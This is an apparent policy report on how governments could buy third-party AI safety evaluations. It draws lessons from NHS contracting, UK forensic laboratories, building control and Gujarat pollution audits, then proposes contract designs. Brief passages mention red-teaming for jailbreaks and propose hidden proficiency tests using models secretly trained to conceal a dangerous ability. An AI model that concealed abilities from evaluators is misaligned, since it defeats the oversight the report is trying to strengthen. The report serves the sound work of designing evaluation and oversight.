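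These contracts create another problem for a government that wants developers to test one another. All four companies sell to the military, and their standing with it can change quickly. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks without a ban on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the defence secretary declared the company a supply chain risk and banned its services from government use, although a judge overturned the decision in August. The Pentagon quickly reached agreements with the other three. If the government then hired one of them to test Anthropic's models, that company would be reporting on its competitor to a customer they both wanted.

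### When an evaluator's owner changes

A purchaser could exclude frontier developers from bidding and still end up with an evaluator partly owned by one. Scale AI became the US government's first approved outside evaluator in February 2025, and Meta bought 49% of it four months later.

Scale's planned tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. They would therefore probably have measured general ability more than danger. Scale argued that without outside testers, governments would have to spend time and money on their own facilities and still couldn't meet demand.

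It is unclear what became of the arrangement or how much Meta's purchase damaged trust in Scale. But a developer that sent Scale an unreleased model after June 2025 would have been sending it to a company almost half owned by a competitor. Good internal barriers might have kept Meta's staff from seeing the model, but the developer would have had to trust that they worked. Because Meta owned less than half of Scale, a contract that excluded only companies majority-owned by a developer would not have excluded it.

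Ownership can also make companies less competitive with each other than they seem. Ehsan reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, and made a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in a single quarter. If Microsoft tested an OpenAI model and found a serious fault, the finding could reduce the value of Microsoft's stake. A company that owns a large share of a competitor may therefore prefer not to find faults in that competitor's models, although the case for developer-bidders assumes that it wants to.

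### Optometrists and cataract clinics

A similar conflict of interest has arisen in NHS cataract surgery. Patients usually ask their optometrist where to have the operation, because they cannot easily compare clinics themselves. Some private clinics pay optometrists to do the check-ups after surgery, so an optometrist who refers a patient to one of these clinics may later earn a fee from it.

Researchers interviewed 12 people about the cataract market, and several thought that private clinics' payments to optometrists influenced referrals. One interviewee from the NHS said that some patients who wanted an NHS hospital had ended up at a private clinic that paid their optometrist. Some optometry businesses also share owners with clinics. An interviewee from the private sector believed that one such business sent patients only to its linked clinic, even though there were hospitals much closer,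 but admitted that the evidence was anecdotal.

The clinics also sent representatives to optometrists' practices and ran training evenings, some with free food. An NHS interviewee said this had become "a little bit murky", but that purchasers had since brought in a standard procedure for care before and after surgery.

The clinics disagree. One representative said that optometrists receive modest payments for real work, such as checking patients after surgery and entering data, and that these payments are not an incentive to refer. Another said that visits to practices let optometrists ask about waiting times and results, which they need to know before they can recommend a clinic. An interviewee from the NHS said that NHS hospitals had treated optometrists "with contempt for a very long time", so some referrals may have gone to private clinics because the clinics were more helpful. The researchers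 did not measure whether payments changed where patients went.

A government that hires developers to test models would depend on their advice much as a patient depends on an optometrist's. But an optometrist has fairly little to gain from a single referral, while a frontier developer could gain or lose millions from a report on a competitor. Patients can also ask for a different hospital, and many know within weeks whether they can see better. Officials who rely on a biased test might not discover the mistake for years.

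### Work that developers could do

Developers are best suited to work that others can easily check, such as finding jailbreaks. If Google's staff find a prompt that makes a competitor's model explain how to make a nerve agent, officials with suitable expertise can try the prompt themselves. Google's motive then matters much less, because the officials would find out if the fault was invented.

A government could offer rival developers and independent researchers a bounty for each serious fault they report that it can reproduce. This would make it harder for developers to go easy on each other, because if one kept quiet about a fault, someone else might report it and collect the bounty. Bounties would not cover every danger, because some faults take months to find and people may not want to risk doing that much work unpaid.

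Developers can also supply testing tools without seeing a competitor's model. Petri, which Anthropic lists on its *Alignment Science Blog*, uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. It is open source, so an evaluator can inspect the code, change it and run it without telling Anthropic the results. The evaluator should still add its own tests, since a developer's tools will reflect what that developer thought to look for.

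Developers could also lend computing power, because large tests are expensive and developers own or rent a great deal of it. The government would have to make sure that the lender could not read what ran on its computers. It would also need another supplier in case the lender withdrew after an unwelcome result.

Models with public weights are the easiest for a rival to test, since the tester needs no permission and learns no secrets. Testing them can still be very expensive. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking. It then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, who reviewed them and recommended changes but did not repeat the work. A government could pay a developer to do the same with a rival's open model and have independent experts review the results.

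A developer should not decide whether a competitor's model is safe enough to release. That judgement often depends on a search that found no problems, and officials would have to repeat much of the search to know whether it was thorough. The developer should not choose the pass mark either, because it would know which marks its own models could reach. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a bigger role for publicly accountable bodies where companies and outside evaluators both have conflicting incentives. A developer is also poorly suited to running early tests of a competitor's unreleased models, except perhaps when its staff can work at a government site without taking anything away, and even then the competitor would have to agree.

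## Where does the comparison with hospitals fail, and are there closer cases?

Because hospitals differ from AI evaluators, most of the good findings about patient choice don't apply to AI evaluation, but the warnings about hidden quality are more serious. Two closer British cases are forensic science, where police forces buy tests from competing laboratories, and building control, where builders choose between public and private inspectors. Competition in forensic science seems to have worked well for about ten years, but the public laboratory then closed and one company now does most of the work. In building control, competition gave inspectors a reason to please the builders they were checking.

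### No one in the patient's place

A patient who needs a new hip can choose the hospital and will know within months whether the joint works. The people an AI evaluation protects, such as those who might die in an attack planned with a model's help, do not choose the evaluator, and if no attack happens, they do not find out whether the test was any good.

The NHS findings about patient choice do not apply to AI contracts. The warning from the 1990s, when officials chose hospitals without seeing their death rates, applies more strongly, because an evaluator's mistakes may never be discovered.

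### Few models, all different

NHS hospitals replace tens of thousands of hips and knees a year, whereas CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, and those evaluations differed from one another. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the model version tested, and that an updated version needs a new review.

With so few cases, a government could not rank evaluators as it might rank hospitals. Suppose one evaluator misses 10% of dangerous models and another misses 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the government would need each to test about 200 models it already knew were dangerous. The lesson that published results help purchasers choose therefore hardly applies here.

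The lesson about fixed prices also applies less well to AI safety evaluation. The NHS could base its tariff on the average cost of thousands of similar operations, but an average over a few dozen dissimilar tests would be a poor guide to what the next one should cost. Officials would also find it harder to notice when the price of an easy test was too high, so the warning about cream-skimming applies more strongly.

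### Rare and very large harms

A careless surgeon harms one patient at a time, so a hospital's average results are a fair summary of its work, but averages could badly mislead a government that buys AI evaluations. In an example with invented figures, a government buys 50 tests a year and saves £2.5 million by choosing an evaluator that charges £50,000 less per test than a more careful one. Once in a hundred years, a model appears that will cause £50 billion of damage unless the evaluator catches the danger. The careful evaluator would miss it 10% of the time and the cheaper one 20%.

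The extra risk costs an average of £50 million a year, 20 times the saving. But the cheaper evaluator's extra carelessness would matter only about once in a thousand years, and the rest of the time that evaluator would look like better value. The NHS's encouraging average results are therefore weak evidence about AI evaluation, where the danger of skimping on unseen quality is much greater.

Having several providers is also more useful in AI evaluation than in surgery, because two evaluators can test the same model, while surgeons don't repeat a hip replacement to check the first one. If each evaluator misses 20% of dangers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. The real figure would be higher, since evaluators who use the same methods tend to miss the same dangers. This is a reason to pay for more than one evaluation, but it doesn't require evaluators to compete on price.

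### Consent, and the number of buyers and sellers

The threat to switch providers is weaker in AI evaluation than it was in the NHS. A dissatisfied NHS purchaser could sometimes send patients to another hospital, but a government that replaces its AI evaluator still needs the same developers to give the new one access. For the same reason, the NHS's "take or pay" contracts are a stronger warning for AI evaluation.

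Even with 211 local purchasing groups after 2012, the NHS in England seldom put contracts out to tender. A country would probably have one main buyer of frontier AI tests and a handful of sellers, far fewer than a quasi-market needs, so the NHS's difficulty in getting real competition is a stronger warning for AI. The NHS's experience also understates the danger of losing a provider. The NHS would not let a general hospital close when its private operator failed, but a small evaluator that lost its only large contract might go out of business.

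### What the NHS market cost to run

The think tank CHPI, which opposes markets in health care, put the cost of administering the NHS market at £4.5 billion, roughly 4% of NHS spending in England when it repeated the figure in 2017. It also estimated that monitoring 53,000 contracts with private providers cost £700 million, or about £13,000 each. In CHPI's view, this monitoring was only nominal because local NHS bodies could not really supervise so many contracts.

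The estimates are disputable because they include some work, such as planning services and checking on hospitals, that somebody would have to do even if the state ran every hospital. They also leave out any benefit from competition. In a 2011 debate in the BMJ, Simon Stevens, who later ran NHS England, argued that competition could improve services if the NHS used it properly. Mays replied that the evidence was unclear and the transaction costs were considerable. By 2017, according to CHPI, Stevens was telling MPs that the split between purchasers and providers was over.

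The total cost is a weak guide for AI, because a government would sign perhaps dozens of contracts rather than tens of thousands. The cost per contract is more worrying. An extra £13,000 would add about half to the price of a £25,000 automated test, but only 3% to the price of a £400,000 human trial. The trial would probably cost more to supervise, because officials would have to read much more evidence, but it would still be a better candidate for a separate tender than the test.

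### Two markets that look more like AI evaluation

Forensic scientists and building inspectors sell expert judgements about safety or guilt, often to buyers who cannot check them. This table compares them with hospitals and AI evaluators:

| | Planned surgery | Forensic science | Building control | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the provider | The patient, with a GP | The police | Usually the builder or owner | The government or the developer |
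| Who suffers from a mistake | The patient | Defendants, victims and the public | The people in the building | The public |
| When a mistake comes to light | Often within months | Sometimes after decades | Often years later | Perhaps only after a disaster |

The police are the closest equivalent to a government that buys AI tests on the public's behalf. A builder who picks an inspector is in the same position as an AI developer under the American licensing laws.

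### How the public forensic laboratory failed

The Forensic Science Service (FSS) once did most of the scientific work for police forces in England and Wales, such as testing blood, drugs and fibres. In 1999 the government made it a trading fund to give it more financial freedom. In 2005 it became a government-owned company, with an £18 million loan. Ministers intended this to lead to a partnership with private investors, but that never happened. Meanwhile, commercial rivals, many of them founded by former FSS staff, were taking its customers.

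The government gave the company another £50 million from 2009, but by December 2010 the company was losing about £2 million a month and expected to run out of cash in January. *Forensic science*, Brokenshire's ministerial statement announcing the closure, blamed costs far above those of rivals and did not criticise the company's science. The government wanted "a genuine market" in which private laboratories would compete to innovate at the lowest cost.

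A committee of MPs thought this was only part of the explanation. Police forces had cut their spending on outside laboratories and were doing more of the work themselves, so the company's customers were becoming its competitors. The government replied in the Home Office's *The Forensic Science Service* (2011) that police laboratories had made little difference. It said the market had shrunk because competition lowered prices, forces sent fewer samples, and an earlier programme had inflated demand for DNA tests. But neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs could tell the MPs the full cost of the police's own forensic work, so it is hard to know who was right.

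High costs must have mattered, because the FSS lost market share in every tender. But it still had about 60% of the outside work, and it had to plan without being told the size of the market. The MPs also understood that complex, interpretive work was unprofitable under the police contracts. The Home Office answered that the contracts paid "the market price for services, whether complex or not". This doesn't address the MPs' concern, because the price the police will pay for a difficult analysis may be too low to keep anyone doing it.

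The NHS has kept its hospitals going, so we cannot learn from them what happens when a public provider has to fund itself from sales and fails. A government that made AISI earn its budget by winning contracts would take the same risk as the government that turned the FSS into a company.

### Private laboratories after 2012

The Forensic Science Service (FSS) closed in 2012. London's Metropolitan Police took over much of its own casework and bought laboratory analysis from outside, while most other forces turned to private companies. More than three-quarters of 365 scientists who answered a New Scientist survey, some of them former FSS staff, predicted more wrongful convictions, according to The Justice Gap. UK Parliament's *Forensic science changes could jeopardise criminal justice system* (2013) reported MPs' warning that the lack of a strategy put the justice system at risk. The National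 Audit Office's *The Home Office's oversight of forensic services* (2014) noted the MPs' complaint that nobody had data on the market's overall size.

The scientists' prediction is still hard to test because wrongful convictions can take decades to come to light. Peter Sullivan spent 38 years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him in 2025, and he was convicted long before police forces bought forensic tests in a market. If a poor test led to a wrongful conviction in 2015, the error might not be discovered until the 2050s.

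The financial failures are much clearer. Key Forensic Services went into administration, a form of insolvency, and a holding company bought it in 2018. Cellmark, one of the largest laboratories, got into financial trouble in 2024. Mark Pearse, a director of its rival Eurofins, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2025 that Cellmark's costs had risen far above the prices in its old contracts, and that the pandemic had changed the kind of work it received. The police estimated that a disorderly collapse would cost taxpayers about £30 million. Eurofins bought Cellmark in August 2024, after the competition authority investigated the deal.

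That purchase left one company with more than 80% of the outside work, making it more dominant than the public laboratory the market was supposed to replace. Some of the savings did not last. Pearse said the market had grown from £60–65 million around 2019 to £100–110 million now, mainly because prices had risen and not because the police were sending more work. Eurofins gains from higher prices, but two insolvencies or near-insolvencies among the main laboratories support the view that the old prices were too low.

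A dominant supplier is also hard to discipline. In its February 2026 report, *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee worried that the Forensic Science Regulator might be unwilling to punish a company the courts could not do without. Public laboratories can be hard to discipline for the same reason. Angela Gallop, a forensic scientist, told the committee in evidence for *Forensic science* (2025) that the regulator had postponed accreditation deadlines when police forces warned that they could not meet them and that the system would collapse if they had to stop testing. If one firm did most of a country's AI evaluations, officials might find it just as hard to ban that firm after a bad mistake.

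### What the police stopped buying

Police forces often order specific tests from a price list, and a police unit usually decides which items to send. Pearse explained that a DNA test can show whose DNA is on a knife, but a court may need to know how the DNA got there, which takes a scientist who has thought about the whole case. A government that ordered only automated biology tests would make the same mistake.

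A recent £40 million tender, which covered about 35% of police forces, shows how hard it is to buy expertise through a competition. The police divided the work into 12 lots and asked bidders to describe their capability for each. Pearse complained that none of the roughly 18 questions let bidders explain what they could do in a particular discipline. In forensic ecology, a small and difficult specialism, price decided the outcome. Des Vanhinsbergh, who runs Key, was happier with the tender, in which his company had done well. He objected mainly to another type of contract, in which one large company manages all of a force's forensic work, because smaller firms cannot bid for that work directly.

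Specialists disappear if nobody orders their work. Fibre analysis helped solve the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a teenager killed by racists in London in 1993. Scientists looking directly for blood had missed it, and found it only after they followed textile fibres. Peers now list fibre analysis among the skills at severe risk, largely because changes in police practice have left laboratories with too little work to sustain it. Key makes about 1% of its revenue from fibres and similar traces, and Eurofins about 4%.

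The NHS evidence on cream-skimming mainly concerns work that providers refuse to do, whereas in forensic science much of the damage has come from buyers cutting their spending. If an AI institute bought only automated tests for five years, it might find no one left to run a human trial when it needed one.

### In defence of the forensic market

Gallop, one of the sternest critics of today's system, thinks the 2000s were the best time for forensic science. Competition cut costs and backlogs, made laboratories much faster and gave them a reason to try new ideas. She said private companies had helped solve several notorious old murders, including those of Damilola Taylor and Rachel Nickell. She blames the later trouble on how the government ran and funded the market, not on the market itself.

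She worked on some of these cases, so she is not a neutral judge of them. But the cases are good evidence for having more than one laboratory, because the new scientists found what earlier ones had overlooked. She noticed that each company had its own strengths and ways of thinking, which a single organisation with several laboratories would not have.

However, during those good years the FSS was still the largest laboratory, so the police had a public service to fall back on while newer companies experimented. Those years therefore show that a mixed system worked, and prove less about private competition itself. The mixed system did not last, because the public laboratory funded itself from contracts that it kept losing.

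Public provision has problems too. Pearse said every public forensic institute he saw in Europe had backlogs. In the Netherlands, Eurofins now does two-thirds of the DNA profiling for the police and justice system, while a public institute has kept a much wider range of work. Pearse was describing his own company's business, but the division is sensible because DNA profiling is routine enough to specify and check, and the state keeps scientists who can do the rest.

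Parliamentary inquiries have increasingly called for a stronger public role. Peers urged immediate reform in 2019, in UK Parliament's *UK forensic science is in a state of crisis*. In 2025 the Westminster Commission, set up by a cross-party group of parliamentarians, said forensic science was in a "graveyard spiral". The peers' 2026 report proposed a national institute to protect specialist skills and oversee research. The government has announced plans for a national forensic service as part of police reform, but the peers found its proposals very vague.

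### How builders came to choose their inspectors

Building control is the system for checking whether construction work meets legal safety standards. Inspectors look at plans, visit sites and issue a certificate when they are satisfied. In England, local councils did this work until the Building Act of 1984 let private "approved inspectors" compete with them. The government hoped competition would increase efficiency and give builders more choice. Councils kept the duty to take legal action against unsafe work.

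The National House Building Council, which the government approved in 1986, was at first the only private inspector. The industry objected to its monopoly, and a register for other private inspectors opened in 1997. Many builders moved to private firms because they were quicker and more flexible. In 2012 and 2013, the government abolished several requirements for builders to tell the local council when work reached a key stage, which gave inspectors more discretion over when to visit.

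In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a council-owned block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The building had recently been refurbished with combustible cladding, and the council's own building control department had passed it, not a private inspector. The council was leading large building projects while its own staff were responsible for checking them.

The public inquiry's final report, in 2024, nevertheless concluded that competition had damaged the whole system. It found that many clients, contractors and architects saw building control mainly as "a source of advice and assistance", and attributed this partly to "the introduction of commercial interests into the system". Private inspectors had a reason to win and keep clients, and councils had a similar conflict of interest because they had to compete with them.

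A council that competes for builders' business has a reason to please the people it is supposed to police. NHS hospitals don't face this conflict when they compete for patients, because patients are the people they are supposed to help. AISI and CAISI could come under the same pressure as the council, because a developer that disliked their questions could offer early access to a friendlier private evaluator instead. The public institutes might then start to treat developers as clients in order to keep their access.

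### The reforms since Grenfell

The Building Safety Act of 2022 ended the choice of building control body for higher-risk buildings, such as tall blocks of flats, and gave the job to a new public regulator. For most other building work, the builder or owner can still choose. The Act also requires every building inspector to register.

On the inquiry's recommendation, the government asked a panel under Judith Hackitt, an engineer, to review what remained of the market. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026) reported in May that nobody designing the system from scratch would let builders choose their own regulator. It found that competition could push fees below the cost of doing the job properly and so encourage lighter inspections. Witnesses described extensions that inspectors had visited only at the end, when structural defects were already hidden.

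Private inspectors also have no power to stop dangerous work. If a builder will not fix a problem, the firm must hand the job back to the council. The panel heard that some firms delay this to avoid upsetting a client. Some firms, including the Assent Group, have collapsed and left councils to finish their inspections at short notice. Some of these had charged too little for their work.

This evidence is mostly testimony. The panel did not compare defects in buildings passed by public and private inspectors, and would have struggled to, because national data do not reliably record inspections or their results. After 40 years of competition, it is still unclear which kind of inspector does the better job in England. An AI evaluation market could easily have the same problem, with far fewer cases to learn from.

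The Building Control Independent Panel proposed that independent public bodies should eventually assign an inspector to each project, based on risk, competence and capacity. In the meantime, builders could state a preference. The panel wanted to explore set fees for standard inspections and minimum numbers of site visits, so that inspectors could not win work by promising fewer visits. It also proposed letting private inspectors issue stop notices. According to the UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), the government accepted the panel's diagnosis but promised only further analysis and consultation on its recommendations. None of the proposals for assigning inspectors has therefore been tried.

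The credit-rating agencies showed the danger of letting a seller choose who judges its product. Building control shows that a public competitor does not necessarily keep standards up, since it may have to lower them to keep its share of the work. This matters more for compulsory audits like those in Illinois than for a government that picks and pays the evaluator itself.

### What private inspectors are good for

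The panel wanted to keep private inspectors. They had filled gaps as councils lost staff, and private firms can pay experienced people more than councils can. Official data suggest that England is already about 2,000 inspectors short, with another 1,500 likely to retire by 2035, so it needs both private and council inspectors. The panel also stressed that most unsafe work starts with designers and builders, and that an inspector cannot catch every mistake. By its reasoning, ending builders' choice of inspector would remove the main conflict of interest without ending private provision.

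Some organisations also sell a warranty on the houses they inspect. If they miss a serious defect, they or a partner may have to pay for it, which should make them more careful. Critics told the panel that the warranty can subsidise cheap inspections and that one visit may serve for both the inspection and the warranty. The panel did not object in principle, provided the rules on warranties improved.

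An AI evaluator could offer a similar guarantee against small, common failures, such as a chatbot that leaks customers' data, but the guarantee would be of little use against the worst dangers. A warranty provider can set aside enough money to repair a few hundred faulty roofs, whereas an evaluator that missed a catastrophic danger would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Even if it expected to miss one eventually, it could collect fees for years beforehand.

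A public body that takes over from failed firms also needs money to do so. Councils have to accept abandoned building projects, but they cannot always hire more inspectors in time, and fee rules limit how much of their costs they can recover. AISI would face a harder version of this problem if an evaluator collapsed two weeks before a model's release, because it would have to take over the work before the launch.

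## How could evaluation contracts be written to avoid these failures?

The remedy with the best evidence is to stop the tested company from choosing and paying its tester, and to re-check a random sample of the tester's work. When researchers tried this with pollution auditors in India, false reports fell by about 80%. Most other contract terms have weaker evidence, and nearly all make an evaluation more expensive.

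### Stopping evaluators from picking the easy tests

A government could pay more for hard tests. Britain tried something similar in the Work Programme, which paid contractors mostly for getting unemployed people into jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions sorted claimants into groups and paid more for those it expected to be harder to place, such as people whose illness or disability limited the work they could do.

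The higher fees did not solve the problem. The Public Accounts Committee's *Work programme* (2014) reported that almost 90% of claimants on the main sickness and disability benefit had not moved into jobs. Contractors still concentrated on easier cases and "parked" the harder ones, giving them little help. *Support All*, a study of the contractors and their published results, found the same behaviour.

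Contractors were spending less than half of what they had promised on harder-to-help people, according to IBTimes UK's *Public Accounts Committee Uncovers 'Scandal' of Work Programme*. Public Sector Executive reported that the contractors' trade association insisted spending on claimants with health problems had risen. Both could be true if the contractors had promised a lot. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* was more favourable, finding that the scheme performed about as well as earlier ones while reducing costs and the risk of paying for failure.

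Payment by results probably caused part of the trouble. If a contractor thinks a claimant has a 5% chance of getting a job, a £10,000 success fee is worth only £500 to it. An AI evaluator paid for completing a test would not face that problem, so a higher fee for hard tests might work better. But the evaluator could still take the fee and do the test badly.

The government could also assign the tests. It would name the model, the risk and the minimum method, such as a trial with at least 60 volunteers, and the evaluator could refuse only on grounds listed in the contract. Officials should write that list before inviting bids, because providers are slow to shorten lists of their own. In NHS England's 2025 agreement, *Elective recovery*, private hospitals promised to review their reasons for excluding patients. The first treatment centre had opened more than 20 years earlier.

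An evaluator can still neglect a hard test that the government assigns to it, even if it can't refuse the test. Work Programme contractors didn't need to turn anyone away, because they could accept people and then do little for them. The government therefore also has to check how much work the evaluator did.

Another option is to put easy and hard tests of the same model into one contract, so that nobody can bid for the easy ones alone. This would shut out small specialists unless they could work as subcontractors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this kind of subcontracting for audits that need several kinds of expertise, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole job.

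### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

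Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new rules, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

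1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

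Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. This showed how bad the old audits were. For particulates (dust and soot), auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had a habit of reporting figures just under the limit, which the new rules reduced but did not end:

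| Share of particulate readings just under the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly passed 29% of readings. The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

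About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them, and its penalties fit this pattern. It rarely cut off power to a factory slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or disconnection when readings were more than ten times the limit.

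Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence who audits whom.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the results might fade after two years if the people doing the re-checks started colluding with the auditors.

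### What would carry over to AI

A college that re-measured a chimney's emissions used the same instruments as the auditor and got a reading it could compare with the auditor's. Re-testing an AI model means repeating a search for dangers, which may cost as much as the first search and can also fail to find them. The second evaluator also needs the same version of the model and the same access, so the government would have to agree these terms with the developer in advance.

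Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, but independent firms are a fairly small part of it, and few of those could test a frontier model for biological dangers. If only two firms are qualified, choosing between them at random is little better than alternating. Duflo and colleagues add that longer assignments may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and evaluators probably need time to learn a frontier developer's systems.

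The lesson about price applies more easily to AI evaluation. A bidder that charges 60% of what a proper audit costs is unlikely to carry one out. Officials who buy AI evaluations should estimate the cost of a proper test and ask any bidder well below that figure to explain how it will do the work.

### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues have designed a way to pay AI evaluators that resembles Gujarat's central fund but uses bids as well as assignment. It would work like this:

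1. A law makes AI companies pay an evaluation fee in advance. Companies with more models, or more complicated ones, pay more.
2. A fund administrator, in whose governance neither companies nor evaluators have a role, collects the money. A public body approves its budget and fees, and independent accountants check its books every year.
3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts. These pay for ordinary evaluations, a protected reserve for re-tests and incidents, grants for new methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block a re-test.
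4. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation.
5. An independent committee first rejects bidders without the necessary methods, expertise, security or staff. Only then does it compare prices. If several bidders qualify, the administrator can rotate the work among them or hold a further competition.
6. The company can object that the chosen evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it cannot choose a replacement.
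7. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator has collected its data, delivered evidence that others can inspect, and submitted its final report.

Parts of this scheme have precedents. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992. Listed companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors, though they still hire those auditors themselves. The full scheme is untested, and several of the institutions it needs do not exist yet.

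The procedure's most useful feature for a government buyer is the quality threshold at step 5. A bidder that falls below it cannot win, however low its price. But bidders then have a reason to offer only just enough quality to pass, so officials should set the threshold at the standard they actually want. Kalkar and colleagues would also count the results of earlier quality reviews, which are harder to fake than a plan.

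Paying evaluators more for finding more failures would reward exaggeration. The bonus for pollution auditors in Gujarat avoided this problem because it rewarded agreement with a re-check, so auditors who reported too much pollution lost money, as did those who reported too little. An AI evaluation contract could include a similar bonus for tests that someone else repeats.

### Who else could pay?

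*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to payment by the tested company. Insurers could pay, or a regulator could run a pool. Business customers in regulated or high-stakes sectors could contribute, or the whole industry could pay a levy. The paper recommends none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

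The paper describes insurers as natural buyers of audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But insurance, like the warranties some building inspectors sell, suits everyday failures better than catastrophes, because the policy limit caps an insurer's loss. The paper also describes insurance as better suited to the risks of using AI than to the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

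Business customers mostly want to know whether a product will work for them, and have less reason to pay for tests that protect other people. An industry-run levy would be independent of any one company but not of the companies as a group. That leaves a public pool or ordinary taxes to fund tests of dangerous abilities. Either would keep the developer from choosing its evaluator, so the choice between them is mainly about who should pay.

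### How large would the penalty have to be?

Suppose an evaluator can save £200,000 on a contract by skimping, perhaps by using fewer experts and giving the model fewer attempts. After the reports arrive, the government picks one contract in ten at random and has someone else repeat the test. If the evaluator skimped, the repeat test reveals it 60% of the time.

The government will therefore catch a skimping evaluator 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6). If the penalty is P, skimping costs the evaluator 0.06 × P on average. This has to be more than the £200,000 it saves, so the penalty must exceed about £3.3 million. In general:

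penalty > saving from skimping ÷ (share of contracts re-tested × chance that a re-test exposes skimping)

More frequent re-tests allow a smaller penalty but cost more. If each re-test costs £400,000, the choice looks like this:

| Share of contracts re-tested | Smallest penalty that deters skimping | Average re-testing cost per contract |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £3.33 million | £40,000 |
| 25% | £1.33 million | £100,000 |
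| 50% | £667,000 | £200,000 |
| 100% | £333,000 | £400,000 |

A careful evaluator will sometimes fail a re-test through bad luck. If that happens in 5% of re-tests, the penalty has to rise to about £3.6 million to have the same deterrent effect, and an honest firm with 20 contracts would have almost a 10% chance of paying it at least once. A contract should therefore penalise an evaluator only if it didn't do the promised work, even if the second evaluator found something it missed.

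Cheaper checks can also reduce the penalty needed. Officials could read the test records to confirm that the evaluator made the promised 300 attempts and used the promised experts. If these checks cut the possible saving from £200,000 to £50,000, a penalty of about £830,000 would be enough.

Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding proficiency tests in evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. A government might give an evaluator a model that researchers had secretly trained to conceal a known dangerous ability. Such a test would reveal gross carelessness, but the models would be expensive to make and the government would have to guard them well.

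### Could a small evaluator pay it?

Most specialist evaluators could not pay a £3.3 million penalty. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50. If an evaluator paid 20 staff £100,000 each a year, the penalty would equal about 20 months of their wages.

A firm also cannot lose more than it has. A £3.3 million penalty deters a firm with £500,000 no more than a £500,000 penalty would, so the government would have to re-test two contracts in three to deter skimping. A large consulting firm could pay the full amount. Heavy penalties might therefore drive out the specialists and leave the work to bigger companies, which often have other business with AI developers.

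The loss of future work is a better threat for a small firm. Suppose the firm with £500,000 also expects £1.5 million in profit from later government contracts, and would lose all of them if it were caught skimping. It would then have £2 million at stake, so re-testing one contract in six would be enough. This works only if the contracts are profitable and the firm believes the government would stop hiring it. The firm may not believe that if the government has nobody else to hire, which is a reason to fund new evaluators even if the existing ones are cheaper.

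*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small auditors might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a developer could sue them over an honest but damaging report. It proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. A government could offer this protection and still penalize evaluators for skimping, because an evaluator that skimped would not have followed good practice.

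### Protecting the public institute's skills

A government that wants to keep its own testers in practice can reserve some hard tests for them. For example, AISI might run at least one human trial and one demanding hacking test itself each year, and contract out similar work beyond that. No study shows how large the reserved share should be. Reserving work leaves less for contractors and may delay tests when the institute is busy.

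Kalkar and colleagues would not let the body that approves and oversees evaluators carry out evaluations itself. If AISI kept testing, a separate office would have to approve and oversee evaluators, though it could borrow AISI's staff to judge the bids. AISI could then do many of the re-tests, which would also keep its staff in practice. Because AISI would be competing with the contractors, it would have some reason to find fault with them, so an independent panel should settle disputes and outside evaluators should re-test some of AISI's work.

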